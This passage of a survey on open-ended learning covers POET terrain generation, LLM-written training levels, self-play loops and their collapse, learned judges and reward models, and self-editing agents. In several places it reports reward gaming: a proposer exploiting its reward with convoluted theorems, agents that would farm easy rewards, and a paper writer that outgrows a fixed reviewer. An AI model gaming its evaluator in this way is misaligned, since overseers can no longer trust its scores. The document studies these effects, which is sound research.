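Both controls attempted terrains that POET had already solved, which favours POET. These comparisons don't show that POET could solve a difficult terrain chosen by somebody else, and Wang and colleagues say it can't guarantee reaching a particular target. The curriculum's computing budget covered only the training along the successful line of terrains, not the computation POET used on other branches. For a designer with one fixed goal, the total computation would matter.

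### A richer way to describe terrain

The original POET described each terrain with a few numbers, such as the range of stump heights. It could make the stumps taller or combine them with gaps, but it could not produce an obstacle that the designers had not listed. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the numbers with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The network starts with a simple structure that produces flat or sloping ground, and mutations add nodes and connections that can produce more intricate shapes.

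This required a new measure of novelty, since there were no longer stump heights to compare. Enhanced POET compares terrains by how the walkers rank on them. It tests all current and archived walkers on each terrain, limits very high and very low scores, and converts the scores into ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. The distance between two terrains is the distance between their lists of ranks.

Suppose walkers A, B and C finish in that order on flat ground, but a stumpy course reverses the order because C lifts its legs high. On a scale where first and last place are 1 apart, A and C each move by 1 and B stays put, so the distance between the courses is √2, or about 1.4. If a slightly bumpier course leaves the order unchanged, its distance from the flat course is 0, however different it looks. The measure doesn't depend on any feature of the terrain, so it could work in other settings. On the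 original terrains, it needed about 82% more computation than the handmade measure to achieve the same variety and difficulty. A stricter rule for transfers saved about a fifth of the original computation.

Wang and colleagues also introduced a measure of progress called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A terrain counts if it was neither too easy nor too hard when tested against every walker produced so far in the run, and if a walker later solves it. The second condition excludes impossible terrains. It also helps answer the objection that POET is just wandering at random, because new terrains don't raise the count unless walkers solve them.

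Over five runs of each system, the original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count was still rising at 60,000, although more slowly after 30,000 because harder terrains took longer to learn. Direct training and a simple curriculum again did much worse than POET on terrains from the middle and end of the runs, even when Wang and colleagues tried a second learning algorithm.

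ANNECS doesn't distinguish between kinds of novelty, so the fiftieth terrain that requires jumping adds as much to the count as the first. The new encoding is a function that gives one height for each position, so it can't describe a tunnel, an overhang or a moving platform. Wang and colleagues expect that the walker will eventually run out of new terrain it could physically cross, and the count would then stop rising. They attribute that limit to the obstacle-course world and consider the algorithm itself "arguably unbounded".

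### Evolving networks and bodies

The learner can also limit the process. Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022) suspected in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning* that Enhanced POET's walkers would eventually need larger networks than the designers had given them. Their version, ATEP, let each walker's network start small and gain nodes and connections through evolution.

The ANNECS count for fixed networks with two layers of 40 nodes began to rise more slowly after about 13,000 iterations, while the count for the best version of ATEP kept rising steadily. That version's walkers also solved 90% of 60 recent terrains from the other systems. Versions of ATEP with random transfers or no transfers did poorly.

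Nasir and colleagues see this as evidence that fixed networks run out of capacity. However, the best version of ATEP generally used fewer nodes than the fixed networks, and its different training method or transfer rule could explain the improvement. The paper has only two runs per method because a single run took between 50,000 and 200,000 hours of processor time. Nasir's 2023 thesis, also titled *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*, gives the ANNECS results over five runs.

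*Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment* (Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette, 2021) lets POET change the walkers' bodies as well. Eight numbers set the length and width of the leg segments. Bodies and controllers are hard to evolve together because a controller adapts to one body, and almost any change to that body then makes the walker perform worse, so the search tends to settle on a body too early.

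One study compared POET with training on flat ground and with a handmade curriculum that rotated through five terrains. Over ten runs of each, POET kept a wider variety of walker bodies and found good controllers for more of them. But walkers from the handmade curriculum did best on the hardest unfamiliar terrains. That curriculum changed the terrain every five generations, so a walker had to cope with all five to survive, whereas POET's walkers could specialise. POET's terrains had also not become very difficult by the end of these fairly short runs.

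Even when bodies can evolve, the system produces only two-legged walkers. In biology's major transitions, cells joined to form organisms and organisms formed societies. *Open-ended Neuroevolution* contrasts these transitions with attempts to reproduce them on computers, which have come closest to succeeding in abstract mathematical games.

### Writing worlds as programs

Program code can describe far more kinds of world than a list of obstacle sizes can, because it can change the rules and goals as well as the layout. Random changes to code usually break it, but a language model can write a working program from a description.

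*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) applies this approach to Craftax, a game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights its way down through a series of floors. Later achievements depend on earlier ones, so agents rarely get far enough to practise the harder skills. The paper's system, DiCode, uses the language model Qwen3-235B to write training levels as Python programs. Each program sets the starting conditions, the rules and a goal.

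DiCode first chooses a parent level that the agent completes at least half the time. If the level already has offspring, the agent must complete those less than a quarter of the time. Among the levels that qualify, DiCode favours those with a high learnability score. The language model receives a description of the parent and the agent's results, describes a new level, and then writes the code. DiCode runs each program briefly and discards any that fail. The agent trains on new levels, old levels and the normal game, which always takes up 20% of training.

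Completing a level's goal earns a bonus of at least twice the agent's recent average score in the normal game. Without this bonus, the agent would collect easy rewards and ignore the goal, and the language model would wrongly rate the level as too hard.

One early level provided extra supplies and ready-made workstations so that the agent could practise making iron armour. After the agent mastered it, the language model wrote a version with a broader goal and none of this help. Later levels added more enemies or sent the agent to deeper floors. The agent's average success rate across the training levels stayed near one half.

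Mitsides and colleagues trained agents with each method for two billion steps, using eight random seeds, and tested them on 1,024 unseen Craftax worlds. DiCode's average score was 48.55, 17% higher than the best alternative's 41.59.

| Achievement | DiCode | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Make iron armour | 47% | 15% |
| Reach the Gnomish Mines | 32% | 9% |
| Defeat a gnome warrior | 15% | 0% |
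| Defeat a gnome archer | 11% | 0% |
| Make a diamond sword | 6% | 3% |

The best alternative was the same learning algorithm with no curriculum. Prioritized Level Replay and Sampling for Learnability, which had helped in mazes and robot navigation, did no better than that here. Choosing problems well helps little if the available problems don't include the ones the learner needs, and these methods could choose only between random seeds, which changed the layout of the world but not its rules or the order in which the agent had to acquire skills.

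Mitsides and colleagues then removed or weakened parts of DiCode, using five seeds for each variant.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full DiCode | 48.55 |
| Parent level chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Smaller language model (80B) | 45.88 |
| Smallest language model (30B) | 44.38 |
| Language model sets only the goal | 42.82 |
| No parent level or agent results in the prompt | 41.12 |

Most of the benefit disappeared when the language model could set goals but couldn't change the starting conditions or rules. All of it disappeared when the model wrote levels without a parent level or the agent's results to guide it, so varied code alone was not enough. Choosing parent levels at random lowered the average only slightly, but success against gnome warriors fell from about 15% to 0.6%.

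These results show that code can provide stepping stones towards a fixed game. They don't show whether the levels would stay novel if training continued, which ANNECS is meant to measure for POET. The figure of two billion steps also excludes the computing needed to run the language model.

DiCode's programs still run inside the Craftax engine. The language model can change how much damage a weapon does or what the agent must do to unlock a floor, but it can't add physics that the engine doesn't support. The fixed engine keeps the levels consistent and playable but limits what they can contain.

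## What happens when language models write their own training problems?

DiCode's language model writes levels for a separate agent, but language models can also write exercises for themselves. A proposer writes a question, a solver attempts it several times, and training updates both. A new question has no answer key, and a model that writes its own key may get it wrong. Absolute Zero (2025) gets its answers by running code, while R-Zero (2025) takes a vote among the solver's attempts.

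### Answers from running code

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to play both roles. Each task involves a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. In deduction tasks, the solver predicts the output. In abduction tasks, it finds an input that gives a known output. In induction tasks, it writes a program to fit a description and some example inputs and outputs.

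For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only the program and the input. Python runs the program, and the output becomes part of the exercise, so the proposer can't supply a wrong answer. The system discards programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. This rule is a gate, meaning it decides which proposed problems may enter training.

If the solver's success rate on a task is p, the proposer's reward is

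1 − p when p is between 0 and 1, and 0 when p is exactly 0 or 1

Zhao and colleagues wanted tasks of moderate difficulty, but this formula gives the highest rewards for tasks that the solver almost never completes. If the solver succeeds once in ten attempts, the proposer receives 0.9, and if it succeeds five times, the proposer receives 0.5. The learnability score, p(1 − p), would be higher for the task with five successes. The solver receives 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one.

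The researchers tested the models on coding and mathematics problems written by people, which played no part in the self-play.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 3.2 |

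The sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The 7B coder scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems. Some of the coder's gain in mathematics may have come from learning to format answers properly, because an ordinary instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B already scored 37.0. On tests that resembled the training exercises, the 3B model levelled off, while the 7B and 14B models were still improving after 200 training steps.

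### Answers by majority vote

In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) made two copies of one base model, a proposer and a solver, and trained them in turn. Python can't directly check a mathematics problem written in words, so they used the solver's most common answer as the reference.

The solver answers each question ten times, and p̂ is the share of answers that match the most common one. The proposer's reward is

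max(0, 1 − 2|p̂ − ½| − c)

where c is a penalty for repetition, equal to the share of the batch made up of similarly worded questions. If six of the ten answers agree and a quarter of the batch has similar wording, the reward is 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55. Like the learnability score, the first part peaks at one half, but p̂ measures agreement and not accuracy. The six matching answers could all be wrong.

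In each round, the proposer trains for five steps and then writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps the questions on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree. The solver then trains on these for 15 steps, earning a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the majority. The *R-Zero* project page gives average mathematics scores for each round.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
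| None | 42.58 | 49.18 |
| Questions from an untrained proposer | 44.36 | 51.87 |
| Round 1 | 48.06 | 53.39 |
| Round 2 | 48.44 | 53.84 |
| Round 3 | 49.07 | 54.69 |

About 84% of the 4B model's gain and 76% of the 8B model's came in the first round. The 8B model achieved nearly half of its full gain with questions from a proposer that never adapted.

Further rounds made the models worse. The 4B model's performance dropped sharply in the fourth round, and a 0.6B model peaked after the first. One likely cause was errors in the answer keys. Using GPT-4o as a reference, Huang and colleagues found that the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. The questions also got harder. The first-round solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly, but only 47% of the third round's.

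Wrong answers don't fully explain the decline, though. In a separate check with Gemini, the 0.6B model started getting worse when 71% of its reference answers were correct, while the 4B model reached its best score when only 49% were. Huang and colleagues suggest that training a model on its own output also reduces variety and amplifies the model's biases. A version in which one network played both roles did worse. It peaked after the first round, and by the third only 33% of its reference answers were correct.

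Later work also questions the reward. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a bonus for questions on which different solvers disagree. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) objects that R-Zero's reward measures how confused the solver is, which doesn't show whether a question would help it learn to use tools.

### Is the gate or the reward to blame?

Collapse is a loss of useful variety or correctness in a training loop, after which the solver stops improving or gets worse. Most attempts to prevent it have adjusted the rewards. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the rewards and the gate separately. They trained a single 4B model both to write Python programs and to predict their output, a setup similar to the deduction tasks in Absolute Zero. When the gate was on, it admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

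The solver's reward depended either on Python's actual output (the grounded reward) or on agreement among the solver's own answers. For the agreement reward, the solver answered each problem 16 times, and an answer that appeared k times earned k/16. The proposer earned 1 minus the solver's accuracy, measured against either Python's output or the output the proposer had claimed.

| Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Gate | Python accuracy | Twin-task accuracy |
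|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Python | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Python | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Python | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Before training, the model scored about 0.14 on Python. All three gated runs improved on that, including the two in which the solver's reward never used the correct answer. All four ungated runs fell below 0.01.

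The twin task replaces Python with a small language of 15 operators, which the model had not seen in pretraining. That language's interpreter takes Python's place in the table, and every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number. The model's score started at about 0.53, and only the solvers with the agreement reward collapsed when the gate was off. The improvements with the gate on are less certain, because each score comes from 150 questions and has a standard error of about 0.04.

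The agreement reward can reinforce mistakes. Suppose 12 of the 16 answers agree on a wrong output and the other four are right. Each wrong answer earns 0.75 and each right one earns 0.25, so training makes the wrong answer more common. Once all 16 answers agree, they all earn 1, and nothing in the reward can correct the mistake. Pu and colleagues tracked this by subtracting the solver's true accuracy from its agreement reward. In the ungated Python runs, the gap reached almost 1 within about 200 steps, which means the solver's answers nearly always agreed and were nearly always wrong.

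The solvers with grounded rewards failed on Python for another reason. Without a gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering, side effects or how Python displays decimals. A solver can't learn to predict an answer that changes from run to run. The twin language can't express such programs, so it does part of the gate's job. A grounded solver needs a guarantee that each problem has one definite answer, which some environments have built in.

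R-Zero has no such guarantee. Its filter selects questions by how far the solver's answers agree, and the same answers supply the key.

Among the ungated Python runs with an agreement reward, the one whose proposer used Python's output unexpectedly collapsed faster than the one whose proposer relied on its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, which make the solver's answers converge faster, whether or not those answers are right.

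This explanation is hard to reconcile with their other argument, that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. On the twin task, the run with the grounded proposer also finished higher, scoring 0.38 against 0.18. They report one result per setting, so it isn't clear how general the paradox is.

### A small leak

Pu and colleagues then let some bad programs through the gate. A leak of 5% means the gate admits one in twenty of the programs it should reject, not that 5% of the training problems are bad. They tried seven leak rates with the agreement reward and a proposer that relied on its own claims.

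At a 5% leak, the lowest rate tested, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate output-prediction problems barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. It was still 0.651 at a 20% leak but fell to 0.004 at 40%. A broader average over several kinds of test was 0.329 at a 40% leak, slightly above its starting value, and dropped below that value only at 70%. A designer who watched only this average would have missed the collapse at 40%, whereas the training gap was already a warning sign at 5%.

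They also kept the gate strict for 150 steps before introducing a 5% leak, to test whether early noise was the problem. By step 450, accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for a run that kept the strict gate. Oddly, the late leak did much more harm than the same leak from the beginning, perhaps partly because of variation between runs.

A strict gate prevented collapse, but it didn't keep the solver improving. In one gated run, the solver learned quickly for 160 steps, improved more slowly while it reused old problems, and stopped improving after about 440 steps. Late in training with a strict gate, fewer than 1% of new proposals entered the pool, mostly because the rest were too easy or too hard for the solver. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks instead of loosening the gate.

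### Problems aimed at unsolved targets

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave the proposer outside tasks from the start, using 3,323 target theorems written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but the proposer can still write valid theorems from which the solver learns nothing useful.

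Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role called the Guide. All three roles start from the same 7B model, which had already trained on Lean proofs. Each round works as follows:

1. For every unsolved target, the proposer writes a related theorem that should be easier to prove.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Guide scores each new theorem for its relevance to the target and for how clearly it is stated.
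4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of problems that it solved in no more than half of its attempts.
5. The proposer's reward for each theorem is the Guide's score multiplied by a score for difficulty.

A theorem's difficulty score is 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate on it, except that the score is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. For example, a theorem that the solver proves in two of eight attempts has a difficulty score of 0.75. If the Guide gives it 0.8, the proposer earns 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. For a convoluted theorem of the same difficulty with a Guide score of 0.2, the proposer earns only 0.15.

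The Guide does not change during training, unlike the judges in some other systems. Bailey and colleagues read problems from a long trial run to find flaws, then instructed the Guide to give lower scores to problems that had them.

To estimate how far each method could go, they fitted a curve to the share of targets solved so far, R, after C generated answers:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

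R₀ is the share solved at the start, A is the level the curve approaches with unlimited computing, C_mid is the point where it has risen halfway, and B sets how sharply it rises. Self-Guided Self-Play had a 7% higher A, called the asymptotic solve rate, than the best version of reinforcement learning on the targets alone. It passed that version's estimated limit in fewer than 80 rounds.

After 200 rounds, the 7B model had solved more of the targets than a 671B model from the same family did with four attempts at each. This doesn't show that the small model is a better prover in general, because it had made about 1,600 attempts at every target and trained on its successes, while the large model had no practice on them.

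### Without the Guide, or with a frozen proposer

Bailey and colleagues then removed parts of the method. Without the Guide, the estimated limit fell from 67.1% to 65.5%. That difference is small, since the estimate varied by 1.1% when they refitted the curve to random halves of the data. However, the version with the Guide was ahead throughout training.

The change in the problems was much larger. Without a Guide, the proposer learned to write theorems with long conclusions made of many alternatives joined by "or". More than 80% of its theorems eventually had such conclusions, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and its average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. The solver proved more of these theorems than of those written under the Guide, so it had more to train on, but it solved fewer targets.

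Freezing the proposer also prevents it from exploiting its reward. The version with a frozen proposer did better than reinforcement learning alone but worse than the version without a Guide, whose proposer kept adapting even though it drifted into convoluted problems. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that the frozen proposer could write, so fewer of them were useful.

Removing the targets as well as the Guide hurt performance most. The proposer then wrote many difficult theorems, but the solver did no better than with reinforcement learning alone. The version that removed only the Guide used the same difficulty reward and did much better, so most of the benefit came from showing the proposer an unsolved target.

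The solver's learning method mattered too. With one common method, the solver's answers quickly became almost identical from one attempt to the next. It then solved most problems either every time or never, which gave the proposer almost no reward to learn from. This resembles the disengagement seen in number games, except that the solver's answers lose their variety before the proposer runs out of suitable problems.

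### Different wording, same problem

Several groups blame R-Zero's decline on repetition that its penalty misses. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out that the penalty compares only the wording of questions within one batch. The proposer can therefore reuse questions from earlier rounds, or turn a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels that needs the same calculation. They asked GPT-4o whether R-Zero's new questions repeated earlier ones, and the share judged to be repeats rose from 71% to 84% during training.

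The R-Diverse system uses another language model to turn each question into a short program that solves it. It compares these programs with those for all earlier questions and penalises a new question if its program is too similar to that of any single earlier question or, on average, to the whole collection. The solver also practises on some old questions. With R-Diverse, Qwen3-4B's average mathematics score was 52.6 after five rounds. With R-Zero, the score fell from 49.1 after three rounds to 42.9 after five, almost back to the untrained model's score. R-Diverse reached 49.6 without the penalty for repeating earlier questions and 50.5 without the comparison of programs.

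Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, rewards coverage of the subject directly. The method, called Prism, sorts about 12,500 existing mathematics problems into 128 groups by meaning and assigns each new question to the nearest group. The proposer's reward is

difficulty score × (1 + 5e^(−n/m))

where n counts recent questions in that group and m is the average count across all groups. The multiplier is about 2.8 for a group with an average count and 6 for an empty one. A question that is too easy or too hard still earns nothing, however unusual it is. Prism beat R-Zero by 3.98 points on AMC, a set of competition problems, but its map of mathematics comes from problems that people wrote.

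In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) stop the proposer from using a random 15% or 25% of its vocabulary, without changing the reward. They choose a new set of forbidden words and word fragments for each batch. The proposer can't settle into one template, because some of the words it needs will often be blocked.

A 25% ban on the proposer's vocabulary raised the 8B solver's average score from 39.4 to 43.8. About five-sixths of that gain came from two mathematics competitions, AMC and two years of AIME, and the score on one larger set of mathematics problems fell slightly. The AMC results are noisy, since the comparison model's score had a standard error of 7.7 points. For the 4B model, a 15% ban raised the average from 38.3 to 39.3, while a 25% ban lowered it to 36.5. Dineen and colleagues think the smaller model couldn't work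 around so many missing words.

### Learnable information

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that each round should contain more information that the solver can learn. Difficulty and co-evolution are not enough, they say, because problems can become harder while the solver keeps meeting the same underlying structure.

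They measure this with epiplexity, which depends on the observer's size and computing time. Among all the models, P, that such an observer could use to predict data X, it finds the one with the smallest value of

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

|P| is the length of the model's own description, and the second term is the average amount of information still needed to record the data once the model has made its predictions. Epiplexity is |P| for the best model, so it measures the structure worth learning. What remains looks random to that observer.

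Researchers can estimate epiplexity by training a model on the data and adding up how much its predictions improve. Suppose the model needs 6, 4 and 3 bits to encode three exercises when it first processes them, and 2 bits each after training. The total improvement is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 bits. Random digits would score close to zero because they have no general pattern that could make them easier to predict, as would a sentence that the model already predicts well, because it has little room to improve.

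In small tests based on the three kinds of task in Absolute Zero, induction problems had much higher epiplexity than deduction or abduction problems. Over repeated rounds of self-play, epiplexity rose and fell sharply instead of growing. Liu and colleagues propose three remedies: feeding the solver's improvements back into the proposer and the judge, giving the model more capacity or thinking time as training goes on, and having the model seek out new documents. They acknowledge that epiplexity is a new and little-tested measure, and that some learnable information does not help with the tasks a designer cares about.

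### How to separate the explanations

These accounts partly describe different stages. A gate can keep wrong answers from taking over, and then the supply of useful new problems limits improvement, as in the gated runs of Pu and colleagues. But Pu and colleagues found that no reward they tried prevented collapse without a gate, whereas R-Diverse kept improving for five rounds while training on majority-vote answers. Its filter for agreement may have helped, or five rounds may have been too few for the errors to take over. Running R-Diverse for much longer and checking a sample of its answers would help settle this.

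The papers disagree more deeply about why the loop stops working. Li and colleagues and Mishra expect it to work for longer if the proposer covers more skills or topics. Liu and colleagues argue that a closed loop can use only what the model's weights already contain, and that variety helps only when it brings structure the solver can learn. The theorem-proving results complicate both views, because the proposer without targets wrote plenty of theorems that the solver could learn to prove, but they didn't help. Neither variety nor epiplexity measures whether a problem is relevant to a goal.

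Dineen and colleagues measured both variety and epiplexity, but vocabulary dropout kept both from declining, so their results can't show which one helped the solver. A direct test would change them independently, using problems with verified answers:

| | Low epiplexity | High epiplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Few kinds of method | One familiar method, made hard by long calculations | One family of methods with rules the solver hasn't learned |
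| Many kinds of method | Many familiar methods, made hard by long calculations | Many methods with rules the solver hasn't learned |

Each set would have the same number of problems and the same initial success rate, and an identical copy of one solver would train on each. Solvers trained on the bottom row should do better on new problems if variety matters more, while those trained on the right-hand column should do better if learnable information matters more. Epiplexity would have to be measured with a copy of the same solver, since a larger model might find structure that this one can't.

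Testing whether outside information is necessary would require a longer run. A designer could train with a strict gate and a reward for variety until the solver stopped improving, then continue with two copies. One would receive new documents to write problems about, and the other would receive only a stronger reward for variety. If only the copy with documents started improving again, that would support Liu and colleagues.

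## What happens when the judge and the learning procedure change too?

The Guide in Self-Guided Self-Play scored theorems by the same standard throughout training. A fixed judge keeps scores comparable between rounds, but a learner can outgrow it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) evolved two programs against each other, one that writes scientific papers and one that reviews them. When the reviewer stayed fixed, it was accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers by the end. The reviewer matched human accept-or-reject decisions only 78% of the time, so its approval was weak evidence that a paper was good, and the writer could not raise its score any further.

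Replacing the judge can restore the pressure on the learner to improve, but a changing judge may drift away from correct judgments. If it learns from its own verdicts, it comes to treat its mistakes as correct, as did solvers rewarded for agreeing with their own answers. Most designers therefore give the judge an anchor, a source of correct answers that neither the judge nor the learner can alter.

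*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, identifies the evaluator as the bottleneck in every kind of self-improvement it covers. It ranks evaluators from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided judgment of its own work at the bottom, and reports that improvement has been strongest where the evaluator ranks highest.

Generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014, are an early example of a learned judge. One network generates images, while a second, the judge, learns to distinguish them from real ones. As the judge gets better at spotting fakes, the generator has to make more convincing ones. The judge uses real images as its reference, so it can measure how realistic an image looks but not whether it serves any other purpose.

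### Reward models that learn alongside the policy

A reward model is a network that learns to score behaviour. Zong and colleagues describe PEBBLE, which trains one while the policy is also changing. A scripted teacher serves as the fixed reference. It compares pairs of attempts, and the reward model learns to predict which one the teacher prefers. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE rescores the stored attempts so that the policy doesn't learn from a mixture of old and new scores.

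*RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the outcome of each task as the anchor. It trains language models on long tasks, such as operating a computer, where the final result doesn't show which step went wrong.

1. The policy attempts a task several times. Each attempt has an outcome, O, which is 1 for success and −1 for failure.
2. The reward model judges each step three times. Each judgement, S, is 1 if the step looks useful and −1 if it doesn't.
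3. The policy's reward for the step is R = O + λ × (the average of S), where λ is normally 1.
4. The reward model earns R × S for each judgement.

Suppose two judgements of a step are 1 and the third is −1, so their average is 1/3. If the attempt succeeded, R is 4/3 and each favourable judgement scores 4/3. If it failed, R is −2/3, so each favourable judgement scores −2/3 and the unfavourable one scores 2/3. With λ at 1, the judgements can cancel the outcome but never outweigh it. The reward model learns by comparing its judgements of the same step, so it learns nothing from a step on which all three agree, even if all three are wrong.

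Wang and colleagues let one more part of the system change at a time. The table shows the policy's success rate in each case.

| What changes during training | Text game | Computer use | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 39.0% | 40.4% | 31.3% |
| Policy | 51.1% | 48.3% | 38.8% |
| Policy and reward model | 55.6% | 49.6% | 40.0% |
| Policy, reward model and tasks | 60.2% | 52.1% | 43.2% |

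Training the reward model added 4.5 points in the text game but only 1.3 in computer use, possibly because the computer-use reward model had less room to improve. It already judged 86% of steps correctly, compared with 47% in the text game.

In another test, a policy trained only on the improved reward model's judgements did better than one trained only on outcomes. But the reward model had itself learned from outcomes, so this doesn't show that the anchor is unnecessary.

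### Training verifiers and unit tests

A verifier checks a solver's work, often one step at a time. RL Tango (Zong and colleagues) trains a verifier alongside the solver. The verifier gives feedback on the solver's reasoning and learns from whether the final answer is correct, so its training depends on known answers. CURE applies the same idea to programming by training a model to write unit tests, which are small checks on what a program does.

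Wang and colleagues also train a test writer in their programming experiments. For each task, the solver writes 32 programs and the test writer produces 32 tests. The tests supplied with the task are the anchor. A program counts as correct if it passes all of them, and a new test counts as valid if every correct program passes it.

A valid test earns one point for each incorrect program it catches, and an invalid test loses one point for each incorrect program it lets through. If 20 of the 32 programs are incorrect, a valid test that catches 15 of them earns 15 points. The method needs at least one correct program, because only a correct program can expose an invalid test.

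On the programming problems in LiveBench, a broad benchmark for language models, training the test writer raised the share of valid tests from 27.8% to 73.3%, but the solver's success rate rose only from 38.8% to 40.0%. The training tasks already came with tests that gave the solver a reliable signal, which may explain why a much better judge helped it so little.

### Changing the tasks as well

The full RLAnything system also rewrites its tasks. If the policy succeeds on more than 80% of its attempts at a task, a language model makes the task harder. If the policy succeeds on fewer than 20%, the language model makes the task easier. The language model bases its rewrite on a summary of the errors the reward model found. In one computer task where every attempt failed, the new version included hints about two specific mistakes. A new task replaces the old one only if the policy's success rate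 moves in the intended direction without passing the opposite limit.

Tasks of moderate difficulty also help the reward model, which needs examples of both success and failure. Let p₊ be the chance that it approves a step from a successful attempt, and p₋ the chance that it rejects a step from a failed one. Wang and colleagues prove that if p₊ + p₋ is greater than 1, the average of m judgements ranks the successful step above the failed one with a probability of at least

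1 − e^(−m(p₊ + p₋ − 1)²/4)

With the three judgements used in the experiments, the theorem guarantees only 53%, even for a perfect judge. It shows why more judgements and balanced tasks should help, but it doesn't predict how well the system will work.

Changing the tasks raised the success rate in the text game from 55.6% to 60.2%, and the reward model's accuracy on individual steps from 52.4% to 56.4%. Most of the new tasks seem to have been solvable, since a stronger model solved between 94% and 97% of them at least once in 16 attempts.

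The need for an anchor limited how far the tasks could change. A computer task with a new goal needs a new program to check the result, so Wang and colleagues prepared alternative versions of 47 of the 230 training tasks in advance, along with their checkers.

### Rewards that change without outside intervention

*Continuously Evolving Rewards in an Open-Ended Environment* (Bailey, 2024) studies agents whose reward functions change without an outside judge. The agents, called Ents, live in a simulated world where plants turn light into food. Ents can starve, and two that touch can produce offspring if one has grown large enough and stored enough energy.

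An Ent's reward function has several components, each weighted by a coefficient. An Ent inherits these coefficients from its mother, along with an expectation of how much reward each component will bring over time. It learns through reinforcement learning, and when it becomes a parent, it passes on coefficients and expectations that it has adjusted from its own experience.

The population gave up a behaviour that its original rewards encouraged but that reduced its chances of survival. It also performed a beneficial behaviour more often and responded appropriately to unfamiliar items, although nobody changed the rewards from outside. Agents with a fixed reward function could only have found new ways to pursue the same rewards.

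This result shows that a population can revise what it finds rewarding when its survival is at stake. But Bailey supplied the actions, the initial reward components and the rule for updating them, so the result isn't evidence that agents can invent entirely new goals. The world also had just one species of Ent and one type of plant.

Survival replaces an anchor here, but it may not match what a designer wants. Bailey doubts that a complex ecosystem has a single measure of success, and notes that such a process may not reach the best solution. A designer who wanted Ents to prove theorems would have to build a world where proving theorems helped them survive.

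### Agents that edit their own code

In the designs so far, a person wrote the procedure that turns experience into changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) lets an agent edit part of that procedure. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system starts with a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that controls how the model works. The agent edits a copy of its own code, and a benchmark tests the new version. Successful versions enter an archive and can serve as starting points for later edits.

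The language model, the benchmark, and a handwritten step that studies past results and suggests changes all stay fixed. On the Polyglot programming benchmark, the system's score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

An agent that gets better at programming should also get better at editing its own code, but Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent that gets better at writing poetry won't necessarily get better at improving itself. Their system, Hyperagents, therefore combines two agents in one editable program. The task agent solves problems, and the meta agent edits both the task agent and itself. The language model and the tests stay fixed, and in the main experiments so does the rule for choosing which archived version to edit.

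Hyperagents' designers hadn't tailored it to programming, but it raised its Polyglot score from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. They also tested it on predicting whether conferences would accept papers and on designing rewards for a simulated robot. The scores below are medians over five runs.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
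| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| With the meta agent frozen | 0 | 0.213 |
| Without the archive | 0 | 0.116 |
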